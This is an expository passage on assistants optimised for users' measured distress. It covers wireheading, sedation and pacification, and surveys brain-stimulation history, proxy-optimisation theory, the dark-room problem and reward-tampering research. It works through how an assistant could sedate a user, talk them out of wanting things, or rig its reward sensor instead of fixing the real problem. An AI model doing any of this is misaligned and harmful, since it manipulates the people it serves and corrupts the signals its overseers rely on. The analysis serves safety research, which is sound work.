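# Wireheading and sedation in AI assistants that optimise user wellbeing, and objective terms meant to preserve the user's capability and complexity

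## Assistants that are judged by how their users feel

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that builds machines to detect human emotion and respond to it. Engineers have used it in social robots, wearable stress monitors, tutoring software and conversational assistants. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutoring program that classified a learner's state as one of six emotions. When the learner looked afraid, the program showed a fearful face and spoke in a fearful voice, then switched to a cheerful face and voice to ease the fear and keep the learner working.

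Present-day assistants can hold long conversations, send messages, book appointments and spend money. Developers who want an assistant to be good for its users need a way to score its actions, and users' feelings are an obvious measure. Companies already train chatbots partly on users' reactions. But users can feel better even when their lives have not improved.

### An assistant and its score

Suppose a tenant's boiler breaks in January and the landlord does not answer. Every evening, an assistant on the tenant's phone asks them to rate how bad the day was, from 0 (fine) to 10 (unbearable). The assistant can write to the landlord, look up tenants' rights or order a heater. It can also play music, chat or suggest an early night.

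The assistant's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it knows of the situation. "If the user mentions the cold, draft a letter to the landlord" would be a small part of a policy, though in a modern system the policy sits in the numerical settings of a neural network and nobody writes it out. The reward is a number that comes back after the assistant has acted. Here a lower evening score gives a higher reward, whether or not the boiler is fixed. In reinforcement learning, as Yin and colleagues summarise it, an agent observes a state, acts on it through its policy, receives a reward, and learns by trial and error over many rounds to make the total reward as large as possible. The optimiser is the process that increases the reward. It is usually a training algorithm, which strengthens the behaviour that earned more, but an assistant that plans ahead can partly fill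 this role by comparing the rewards it predicts.

The developer presumably wanted the user to have a tolerable winter. The evening score is a proxy for that, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what the developer cares about. Measured distress is the general term for a proxy like this one, which a system uses to measure how badly the user feels.

Suppose the developer now notices that the assistant sends the user to bed at seven because people complain less when they are asleep. The developer could add a regulariser, a weighted term in the objective that steers the optimiser away from unwanted solutions. If *D* is measured distress and *A* is the number of hours the user spends awake, the assistant could maximise −*D* + λ*A*, where λ is a weight the developer chooses. Setting λ to zero changes nothing, while a very large λ makes the assistant keep the user up all night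 even if they are miserable. Researchers have proposed better terms than hours awake, such as the user's control over events or the variety of the user's life, but these must also be weighted against distress.

### What can stand for wellbeing

Ratings are the easiest signal to collect, and some psychologists think they are the best one. *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2011) cites the suggestion that the simplest good measure may be to ask people repeatedly how they feel right now. But a rating leaves out the person's situation. The same review reports a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but can move little more than an eye or an eyelid. Of those who responded, 72% called themselves moderately happy, and that group averaged +3 on a scale from −5 to +5 whose endpoints were set by the patients' own lives before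 the illness. There is no reason to think they were wrong about their feelings, but an assistant that saw only their ratings could not tell them from people who can move freely.

Questionnaires can ask about more than the moment, including whether life seems meaningful, but the answers can depend on memory. Yin and colleagues compare two methods. Prompting people at random times during the day keeps recall errors small, while having them reconstruct the whole day afterwards gives a broader picture that selective recall can distort. It is also unclear whether an assistant should maximise such a score. Berridge and Kringelbach cite evidence that happiness above about 8 out of 10 may hinder education, wealth and political participation.

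Other signals can be collected without asking the user. Sentiment software classifies text as positive or negative. It is often trained on material such as product reviews, and its accuracy tends to fall on text from other sources. It also doesn't identify the cause of a user's tone. Grief after a death and gloom over bad marks may sound alike but call for quite different help.

Faces and voices reveal a lot about how people feel, but people mask them, sometimes without meaning to, and can smile while angry. Very brief involuntary movements, called micro-expressions, are harder to suppress but also harder to detect, and most of the datasets for training a detector hold only a few hundred samples, largely from laboratories. Even an expression that looks sincere on camera can mislead. Berridge and Kringelbach retell the case of a man with Parkinson's disease who laughed mirthfully whenever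 doctors switched on an electrode deep in his brain. He found it funny at first, then annoying, and finally asked them to stop making him laugh.

Physiological signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and brain waves are difficult to fake but also difficult to interpret. Joy and anxiety are both states of high arousal, so a fast pulse alone does not distinguish them, and a model fitted to one set of people and devices may do badly on another. Combining several signals often works better than relying on one.

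Yin and colleagues find a weakness in the whole approach that combination does not fix: these systems learn correlations between inner states and outward signs. A model may learn that a frown goes with anger, but it typically cannot predict whether the same man would still be angry if he smiled, because intervening on one variable changes the pattern the model learned from. This may not matter much for a system that only observes, but it matters for an assistant, which repeatedly intervenes on its user.

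### A proposal for sustained wellbeing

Yin and colleagues base their remedy on the purpose of emotions, hence the term "teleology", the explanation of things by their ends. In their view, feelings track a person's concerns, the needs and goals behind a passing mood, and an assistant should serve those concerns over the long term. They use gambling to show how mood and concerns can conflict. It can excite a player for years while the player loses money, friendships and a career. Conversely, a researcher's disappointment over a failed project can lead to better work.

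Under the plan, researchers would first collect records of emotionally important events from many people, covering what each person believed, wanted and did, what came of it and how it felt. They would use these records to build a causal model of each person that could predict their reactions to events that have not happened. The assistant would then practise on a population of these simulated people through meta-reinforcement learning, in which training on many varied tasks teaches a system to adapt quickly to a new one. Its reward would give extra weight to concerns whose satisfaction brings lasting good feeling, and would shift weight towards urgent concerns when the user is acutely upset. The target is a state of positive valence (it feels good), moderate arousal and high persistence.

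The paper presents all this as a research programme, without a finished implementation. The reward would clearly improve on the evening score, since a short burst of pleasure would earn little, but part of the original problem remains. The paper defines alignment with wellbeing as the capacity to change the external world to suit people's preferences, yet the reward it sketches is for guiding the user's feelings towards a target. For an anxious user, it suggests breathing exercises and reassurance, and adds that the assistant can help to find the root cause. Someone who is pleasantly and lastingly calm in a freezing flat would seem to meet the target about as well as someone with a working boiler. The full reward could distinguish the two if the assistant checks the user's concerns against the world, but not if it infers them from the user's feelings, and the paper doesn't specify which it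 does.

### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

Wireheading is named after the practice of running current through an electrode in the brain, the purest case of good feeling (or something like it) without good circumstances. In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was studying rats' brains at McGill University when one electrode missed its target. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. Whenever the rat went to one corner of its box, the experimenters gave its brain a mild shock, and it kept going back. Soon they could steer it almost anywhere by rewarding each step with current. They then starved the rat for a day and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of each arm. It learned to run to the point halfway down one arm where the current came on, and it stopped there without reaching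 the food.

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery, and *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gave detailed measurements. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. When the pedal delivered current to the brain, rates ranged from about 200 to 7,000 presses an hour, depending on the site stimulated. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to get more current, and they tolerated far more pain than hungry rats would for food. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again.

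Popular accounts in which the rats press until they die slightly simplify the record. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, pressed until they were physically exhausted, but Olds found something like satiety at sites further forward. An animal that pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day still pressed only 1,000 times a day when it had the pedal for all 24 hours. Rats did starve in later experiments that offered food and brain stimulation together for a limited time each day.

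Experiments on people followed. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University, reported on a patient known as B-19, who pressed his brain-stimulation button over a thousand times in a session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath wrote that the current gave him feelings of pleasure and warmth. But according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, Heath also noticed that B-19 never described the experience as glowingly as one would expect. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that the electrode probably produced "wanting" without "liking", a drive to press again with little enjoyment. They are inferring this from old case notes, and they allow that some other electrode might cause real pleasure. If they are right about B-19, a designer who measured wellbeing by how eagerly users come back would have rated the button very highly, even though he enjoyed it little.

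A later case shows the harm more clearly. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. The current produced erotic sensations, and her verbal abilities deteriorated while it was on. According to extracts in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself throughout the day. She neglected her family and tampered with the device to get more current, and turning the dial gave her an ulcer on her finger. She sometimes begged for limits on her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

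The word "wireheading" comes from fiction. In January 1969 the magazine *Galaxy* printed a novella by Larry Niven, later called "Death by Ecstasy", in which a detective's friend is found dead in a locked apartment. He has apparently starved while a device called a droud fed current to the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven calls people who live this way "wireheads". His *Ringworld* novels add the tasp, a device that stimulates another person's pleasure centre from a distance. His characters consider it a violation to use one on someone who has not agreed. The tasp is a closer parallel to an AI assistant than the droud is, because someone other than the person being stimulated controls it.

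### Tampering, stimulation and sedation

Writers on AI borrowed the word for a machine that does this to itself. For them, wireheading means obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal or its source, without achieving what the reward was meant to track. The boiler assistant would be wireheading if it opened the file of evening scores and filled it with zeros. Its user would still be cold and miserable, and would say so if asked.

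In user wireheading, the assistant acts on the user's pleasure or judgement because these produce its reward. Flattery or an absorbing game may be enough to do this, without an electrode. The user then sincerely reports low distress in the evening, even though no one has contacted the landlord.

In sedation, the assistant makes the user less able to feel, think or act, without necessarily giving them any enjoyment. It might recommend sleeping pills, or steer every conversation away from the flat until the user stops bringing it up.

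The differences between these failures affect how to prevent them. Locking the file stops the assistant from writing zeros, but it doesn't prevent flattery or pills, because the scores recorded in those cases are the user's own. If the measure counts only distress, the assistant can still improve its score by sedating the user. Counting pleasure as well increases the reward for stimulation. Sedation and stimulation can also occur together. The woman with the thalamic electrode had erotic sensations and impaired speech at the same time, and she eventually became almost completely inactive.

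Such cases are examples of pacification, which means lowering measured distress by changing the user when the cause could have been addressed. The condition that the cause could have been addressed is important because much good medicine also works by changing the person. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, a review of work on one of the regions where Olds's rats sought electrical stimulation, describes a patient with cancer in the spine and hip who felt no pain during stimulation. In another group, 12 of 19 patients got partial relief. Low intensities eased pain and higher ones brought wellbeing and relaxation, so the same stimulation could be a treatment or something nearer to wireheading, depending on its intensity. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* discusses relieving treatment-resistant depression by stimulating the medial forebrain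 bundle, a pathway that rats work especially hard to stimulate.

Consent is one way to draw the line. In *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) propose that brain stimulation amounts to mind control when it changes a patient's behaviour, the operator intends the change, and the patient has not consented to it. This definition excludes stimulation that a patient asks for to stop a tremor or relieve depression. Koivuniemi and Otto also discuss a man whose implant, meant for anxiety, did little for the anxiety but greatly reduced his drinking. They argue that doctors in such a case need fresh consent to continue treating the second condition.

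However, an assistant can still pacify someone who agrees to what it does. The cold tenant might gladly accept an evening of soothing music instead of a letter to the landlord, and the boiler would stay broken. But changing the person does not always avoid the cause. Grief has no cause that an assistant could fix, and comfort may be the only help there is. The cause of a phobia lies largely in the person, so therapy that changes the person addresses it directly. Chronic pain that a risky operation might cure is harder to classify, and reasonable people will disagree about whether the cause "could have been addressed". An assistant would have to make that judgement before it could know whether it was helping, and neither an evening score nor a pulse shows what else it might have done.

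## Why minimising measured distress favours pacifying the user

An assistant rewarded for low measured distress will tend to lower it in the easiest and most reliable way, which is often to act on the user directly rather than change the user's circumstances.

Let *w* be the world around the user, including the boiler and the landlord, and *x* the user's own state. Each day's measured distress is a reading *m*(*x*), and the assistant's objective is to minimise the sum of these readings over many days. That sum does not include *w*, which matters only because it affects *x*, as when a cold flat makes the tenant miserable. But the assistant can also affect *x* by acting on the tenant, through conversation, music or pills. Repairing the boiler therefore earns the same reward as anything else that lowers the readings by the same amount.

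Calming the tenant is also easier than arranging a repair. A repair needs a landlord who answers, an engineer and probably a spare part. It takes days, during which the tenant is cold and says so every evening, and it may fail. The assistant can try to calm the tenant immediately, through the phone they are already using, without anyone else's help. An assistant could reason this way without being malicious or misunderstanding its instructions.

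### Four things the assistant could do

The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Suppose the assistant plans over ten steps, each lasting a day, and the tenant has eight goals, such as having friends to dinner, finishing a course and finding a better job. The assistant can choose among four policies.

HELP means pursuing the landlord until the boiler works. The tenant's distress is 6 a day for three days and 1 a day after that, and all eight goals stay within reach. SOOTHE means filling the tenant's evenings with music and chat. Distress is 4 a day, and only four goals stay within reach because the evenings are taken up. SEDATE means keeping the tenant drugged and barely awake. Distress is almost zero, and only one goal stays within reach. MAKE CONTENT means talking the tenant out of wanting a warm flat, or anything else. All eight goals stay within reach because the tenant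 keeps their time and faculties, but the tenant no longer wants any of them.

| Policy | Total distress over ten steps | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|
| HELP | 25 (6 for three steps, then 1 for seven) | 8 |
| SOOTHE | 40 (4 at every step) | 4 |
| SEDATE | 2 | 1 |
| MAKE CONTENT | 3 | 8, none of which the user still wants |

The plain objective is to minimise total distress, with no other term. An assistant that follows it ranks SEDATE first, MAKE CONTENT second, HELP a distant third, and SOOTHE, the mildest kind of pacification on the list, last. The objective strongly favours pacification that works well, though it discourages pacification that works poorly.

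### What the incentive depends on

The result depends on which actions are available. If the assistant can only write letters and play music, it chooses HELP over SOOTHE. The same objective could therefore produce good behaviour for years and then fail when a developer connects the assistant to a pharmacy, or when a new version becomes much more persuasive. Tests on the limited version would not reveal the problem. Blocking only the worst action is not enough, because an assistant that cannot sedate the tenant switches to MAKE CONTENT, which results in just one more point of distress. To make the assistant choose HELP through penalties alone, the developer would have to add more than 23 points to SEDATE and more than 22 to MAKE CONTENT, which requires recognising both actions in advance.

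The planning horizon also affects which action the assistant chooses. An assistant that looks only four days ahead expects 19 points of distress from HELP and 16 from SOOTHE, so it plays music. At five days the two tie at 20, and from six days onwards HELP is better. But a longer horizon doesn't remove the preference for SEDATE, because a tenant with a working boiler still reports 1 point a day, whereas the sedated tenant averages 0.2. If both patterns continued, the gap would widen as the horizon grew. This is a reason to doubt that scoring feelings over the long term, as Yin and colleagues propose, is enough by itself.

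Greater capability can make an assistant more or less likely to pacify the user. The figure of 25 for HELP assumes that the landlord eventually gives in. If the attempt might fail, and failure would leave distress at 6 for all ten days (a total of 60), HELP beats SOOTHE only if it succeeds more than about 57% of the time. An assistant that is good at conversation but bad at getting boilers fixed therefore has a reason to comfort people. Getting better at practical work makes HELP more attractive, but getting better at influencing people makes the other three policies more attractive too. Even an assistant that never failed at practical work would choose SEDATE here.

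All of this assumes the measure omits something important. If the evening questions also covered whether the tenant had got out of bed, SEDATE would look much worse. But any list of questions will be incomplete, and a mathematical result describes what tends to happen to whatever the list leaves out.

### What happens to things the objective omits

The result comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the paper's model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a constraint rules out states with too much of everything, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot acts on the human's behalf by improving a proxy as far as the constraint allows, but the proxy includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

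Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. They call this result unsurprising and add that the final state need not be bad.

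The main theorem shows that fully optimising any incomplete proxy will drive the human's utility to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, an attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, this second condition means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. The condition is also necessary, because without it the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while the human's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Compactness is plausible wherever more of a good thing brings less and less benefit, or requires giving up more and more of everything else.

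Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure than wellbeing, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Overall value rises at first, so a designer who checked early would see an improvement, but it then levels off and falls quickly.

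In the boiler case, the measured attribute is freedom from distress, and the omitted ones include alertness, memory and the ability to act. The theorem does not fit this case exactly, because its proof assumes that giving up some omitted attribute always yields a little more of a measured one, and distress cannot fall below zero. Once a user reached zero, the assistant could reduce distress no further and could stop with the user's faculties largely intact. The theorem therefore does not prove that such an assistant must sedate people. It does explain why minimising distress favours sedation while any distress remains, and few conscious people report none for long.

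Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, so that gains in a suitably chosen proxy become real gains for the human. But the robot would then need to protect many things that nobody has written down. In the second, the human revises the proxy at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that currently matter most. This provably helps if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts. The robot must also leave the human able to revise the proxy. SEDATE violates this last requirement, because a heavily drugged tenant cannot notice that the evening score has become a poor guide.

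### Distress has a floor

Minimising distress and maximising pleasure have different best outcomes. A person who is unconscious or dead has no distress. Suppose a tenant would report a mild distress score of 3 every evening for 30 days. The total is 90 if they are alive and awake for those evenings, and zero if they are unconscious or dead throughout. Zero is the best possible result under an objective that only subtracts distress.

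An unconscious or dead person feels no distress, but feels no pleasure either, so an assistant that maximises pleasure has to keep its user alive and able to feel. Its typical failure is to stimulate the user, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres and the researcher Steven Byrnes's warning about bliss-maximising AI.

If the objective is pleasure minus distress, unconsciousness still scores zero, which is higher than the score for any period the assistant expects to be unpleasant on balance, such as the three cold days before the repair. A developer could also count a missing answer as 10 instead of zero distress, so that the assistant no longer gains from a user who cannot reply. The assistant would then have to keep the user just awake enough to say "fine". That would rule out killing the tenant or putting them in a coma,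 but it would still allow SEDATE, whose total of 2 could come from a drowsy tenant who answers 0 on most evenings.

### The dark room

Cognitive scientists have argued for years about a similar weakness in predictive processing, the theory that the mind's central task is to minimise the error in its predictions about its own experience. The neuroscientist Karl Friston extends this idea to all living things with his free-energy principle, which holds that they act to avoid surprise. A sensation is more surprising, in this sense, the less likely it was under the organism's model of the world. Critics objected that the surest way to avoid surprise would be to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Animals do not do this, and the puzzle of why they don't is called the dark room problem.

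Sun and Firestone (2020) explain in *The Dark Room Problem* that an agent that cares only about prediction error has no reason to mind hunger it can foresee, so hunger would not drive it out of a dark room as it would any real animal. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein on how easy the forecast would be: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

The standard reply appears in Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, argues that an organism minimises *H*(*s*|*m*), the average surprise of its sensations given its own model *m*. A dark room does reduce *H*(*s*), the average unpredictability of the sensations alone, but an animal that has evolved to expect food, light and company would find the room extremely surprising and leave at once,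 while species that have evolved to live in caves stay in them. Thornton, the information theorist, worries that this makes the principle true by definition, because one can always say that an animal expected whatever it ends up doing.

Two later papers attempt fuller replies. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that organisms hold optimistic predictions, some of which are very hard to change. A starving animal may go on predicting adequate blood sugar, and it forages to make the prediction true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that will face many future surprises does better in the long run if it learns about the world now, even if that means some surprise today. In their mathematics, minimising surprise over a sequence of future actions produces a term that rewards expected information gain, so they don't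 have to add one separately.

Sun and Firestone answered both replies in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020). They equip the dark room with an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs, and call it the Homeostatic Room. Every prediction about the body comes true there, yet a person seems unlikely to stay. Adding optimistic predictions, such as hikes and visits to friends, could explain why they would leave, but a prediction is optimistic only if the person wants it to come true. On this view, the theory brings back the desires it was meant to do without. The long-run reply does not easily explain why a dying patient would take a dream holiday, since learning more about the world will be of little further use to them.

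It is hard to say who has won this argument about human minds, but the lesson for designing an assistant is clearer. The Homeostatic Room resembles what SEDATE provides. To explain why the agent leaves the room, each reply adds something to the wish for quiet sensations, either particular expectations about how life should go or a reward for learning. A designer would have to add an equivalent on the user's behalf.

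An assistant that minimises the gap between what its user expects and what the user gets can do so by changing the user's expectations. Sun and Firestone raise the same problem for a thirsty agent, asking why it should look for water when it could simply stop predicting a drink. If a tenant's boiler breaks, the assistant can repair it or teach the tenant to expect the cold. The second option is a version of MAKE CONTENT.

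### Dark rooms in trained agents

Simulated agents do sometimes settle in dark rooms. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that minimises surprise learns to stand still in a maze. In a large grid full of butterflies, an agent with the same objective learns to catch them, which makes its surroundings more orderly. Whether the agent does something useful depends on what its environment lets it do, as in the boiler example. The usual engineering remedy is to reward exploration. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a learning agent that would stay where it predicts the least surprise unless its designer sets one scaling parameter to a positive value, which makes the agent prefer actions that should improve its model of the environment.

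Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, where they earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. Because such rewards are rare early in training, developers often add smaller ones along the way. Wang added one, with a weight of 0.1, for predicting the next observation more accurately than their previous prediction. Models of three sizes all ended up predicting almost perfectly while using all 50 steps of every episode and completing no tasks. The middle-sized model had reached a success rate of 34% early in training before it fell to zero.

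The cause lies in GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at once. It subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the spread of the group's scores. When every attempt fails, the scores differ almost entirely because of tiny differences in the prediction reward, which the division magnifies to full size. The division also cancels the prediction reward's weight, so cutting that weight tenfold made no difference. When Wang removed only the division, the agents succeeded 51.6% of the time, about as often as agents that never had the prediction reward (49.5%). Removing it after the collapse did not help an agent recover.

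These agents made their own experience predictable and had no user to pacify. The collapse also depended on that one division, and several training methods without it avoided collapse under the same reward. But the experiments show that a regulariser with a small λ can still have a large effect under some training methods.

### Rewarding one agent for another's state

Some researchers base an agent's objective on another's condition on purpose, in the hope that the agent will then be kind. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulate agents that try to keep an internal energy level near a set point, much as a body regulates its temperature. An agent's drive, *D*, measures how far it has strayed, and the agent earns reward when its drive falls. Homeostatic coupling adds half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

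*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

A hungry partner then counts as a problem for the agent itself.

Their simplest experiment imitates studies of food sharing in capuchin monkeys. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at every step. The Possessor can eat the food or give it to the Partner. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Low energy gives a drive of about 3.0 and high energy about 0.05, so feeding a hungry Possessor lowers its drive by about 2.9, while feeding a hungry Partner lowers the coupled drive by about 1.5.

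Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. The first was driven only by its own energy level and rarely shared food. The second could also see the Partner's energy, but this made little difference because its drive still depended only on its own. The third had the coupled drive but could not see the Partner's energy. It kept both agents going by passing food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. The fourth had the coupled drive and could see the Partner's energy, and it passed food more selectively. The four versions differed in the same way in two harder settings. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an agent that ran too low on energy could not move until its partner fed it.

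A further experiment comes closer to measured distress because the Possessor saw only the Partner's outward expression, five numbers generated from the Partner's energy. It learned to read these numbers by learning how its own expressions followed its own energy, which worked because both agents expressed themselves in the same way. In the corridor, Possessors that had the coupling and were trained to read expressions kept the pair alive for an average of 2,600 to 2,800 steps. Those that could read expressions but had no coupling kept the pair alive for about 350.

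These results are good evidence that, in simple worlds, information about another's need does not produce help without a motive to use it. They could not have shown sedation, because the only way to improve the Partner's state was to feed it, and letting it starve ended the episode. If the Possessor had also had a drug that relaxed the Partner's expression, then in the version that relies on expressions, the coupled drive would have fallen just as it does after a meal. The Possessor would have kept earning reward for giving the drug until the Partner starved. An assistant whose user is merely dull and idle has no comparable limit.

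*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes a more general objective, kindness, defined as the motivation to maximise another individual's reward. Hewson hopes that kindness would counteract other motives, such as curiosity or a drive for influence, that could lead a capable system to put itself before people.

An assistant cannot observe a person's reward function, so Hewson's algorithm, "Naive Kindness", uses the model itself as a stand-in. The model writes a reply to a message, then writes the response it would give in the other person's place. The algorithm swaps the speakers' names and trains the model on the reward it would have received as the other person. This reward combines human approval ratings with any intrinsic motives the model has. Hewson reports no experiments and acknowledges that the method's main weakness is its assumption that other people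 want what the model wants, which is far from true. The method also ignores third parties, whom a user might ask the model to harm.

Whether this objective favours pacification depends on what "reward" covers. If it means pleasant feeling, the kindest act may be to stimulate the user's brain. Hewson intends something broader, and assumes that people's reward functions already include autonomy, freedom and other good things. SEDATE would then score badly, because the tenant has lost nearly all their freedom. But that result depends on the assumption, and the algorithm gives the assistant no way to learn how much a particular person values freedom. The objective also doesn't specify whether the assistant should go by what the tenant wanted before it influenced them or by what they want afterwards. If it goes by what they want afterwards, MAKE CONTENT counts as very kind.

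## Wireheading, from the agent's own reward to the user's brain

Most formal work on wireheading concerns an agent that interferes with its own reward, with no user involved. This work is still relevant to assistants because developers would naturally use the same safeguards, several of which stop working when the reward comes from a person the assistant can influence.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what a highly capable agent would do if it could edit its own inputs. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could be generating its observations. Each agent's observations first pass through a device that Ring and Orseau call the delusion box. The box initially passes them on unchanged, but at any step the agent can send it a new program. The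 agent then sees that program's output, while the world behind the box carries on as before.

Ring and Orseau considered four agents, each able to program a box that alters its observations. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives with its observations, so it programs the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. A goal-seeking agent scores when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and scores more for getting there sooner, so it uses the box whenever faking those observations is quicker than reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent scores for predicting its next observation, so it makes the box produce something predictable, much like shutting itself in a dark room. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the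 world from output it wrote itself.

The reinforcement learner will start using the box before it is certain that it has one. Let *p* be the probability it gives to having a box, and *r* the average reward it expects from ordinary work. Using the box is worth more than *p*. Ignoring it is worth less than *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if ordinary work in a world without a box would earn the maximum of 1. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). This threshold is about 67% if ordinary work earns 0.5, and about 91% if it earns 0.9. Doing well at ordinary work postpones the switch but doesn't prevent it, unless that work already earns the maximum.

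An agent that uses the box can remain active. The reinforcement learner has to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations and can no longer see the world, which Ring and Orseau think is closer to human drug use. When they also let the environment rewrite an agent's code, the reinforcement learner behaved, under fairly simple conditions, like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because only damage to its code could still lower its reward.

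Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau state these arguments formally but do not fully prove them. Hibbard also considers the knowledge-seeking agent too specialised to be a general design, and proposes defining an agent's goal over its model of the world instead of over its observations. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can earn that reward by shutting its eyes, but this gains it nothing if it is rewarded for believing that the room is clean. The approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard's later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that an agent without one has simpler ways to fail. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

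### Learning what the reward stands for

A goal like "make humans happy" is still difficult to write down. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to let the agent learn the goal from its reward without giving it a reason to falsify that reward. In their model, a principal (a chess judge, say) issues a reward equal to the true value of the world's current state. The agent sees only its sensor's reading, which may differ from the true reward if the agent has tampered with the sensor. A value reinforcement learning agent treats the reading as evidence about what the principal values, and tries to maximise that value.

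Everitt and Hutter prove that the change achieves nothing on its own, because such an agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reinforcement learner would. Suppose a chess agent thinks it two-thirds likely that the principal values a loss at −1, and one-third likely that the principal values it at +1. It can play for a neutral position, worth 0 either way, or it can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report +1. A report of +1 after a loss makes sense only if the principal likes losses, which is the easier goal to satisfy. The agent can therefore foresee that this manufactured evidence will make it certain the principal likes losses, so it gives the deliberate loss a value of 1.

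Everitt and Hutter's solution is a constraint on actions. For each state *s* the agent makes two predictions. *B*(*r*|*s*) is the probability that the sensor will report reward *r*, and *C*(*r*|*s*) is the probability that *r* is what the principal's true values would give, averaged over all the values the agent considers possible. The agent may take an action only if

*B*(*r*|*s*) = *C*(*r*|*s*)

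for every reward *r* and every state *s* to which the action could lead. If the agent loses and fixes the sensor, *B* gives a report of +1 a probability of 1, while *C* gives it one-third, so the constraint forbids the action. Among the actions that remain, the reported reward drops out of the agent's calculation, and only the likely states and their likely true values matter. An honest loss is now worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

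The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. The constraint only stops it from choosing actions in order to push the evidence in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge, where your belief should change when you see the milk, not when you decide to open the door.

They tested the idea in a toy world of 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions (accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at +3). The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with an accurate sensor.

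Everitt and Hutter's theory covers an agent that acts once and receives one reward. An agent could still corrupt its sensor by accident. The designer must also supply two sets of predictions that agree wherever nobody has tampered with anything, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that reliably.

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the cold tenant would hate being sedated, but almost certain that a sedated tenant will rate the day 0, the best score. The rating it expects is then far from the rating it thinks sedation deserves, so the constraint forbids sedation, but only if the developer has already decided that a drugged person's rating is corrupted. In Everitt and Hutter's model, only the agent's sensor can be wrong, never the principal. If the developer treats the tenant as the principal, a sedated tenant's 0 is correct by definition, and the assistant should learn from it that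 sedation is good.

### What an agent can tamper with

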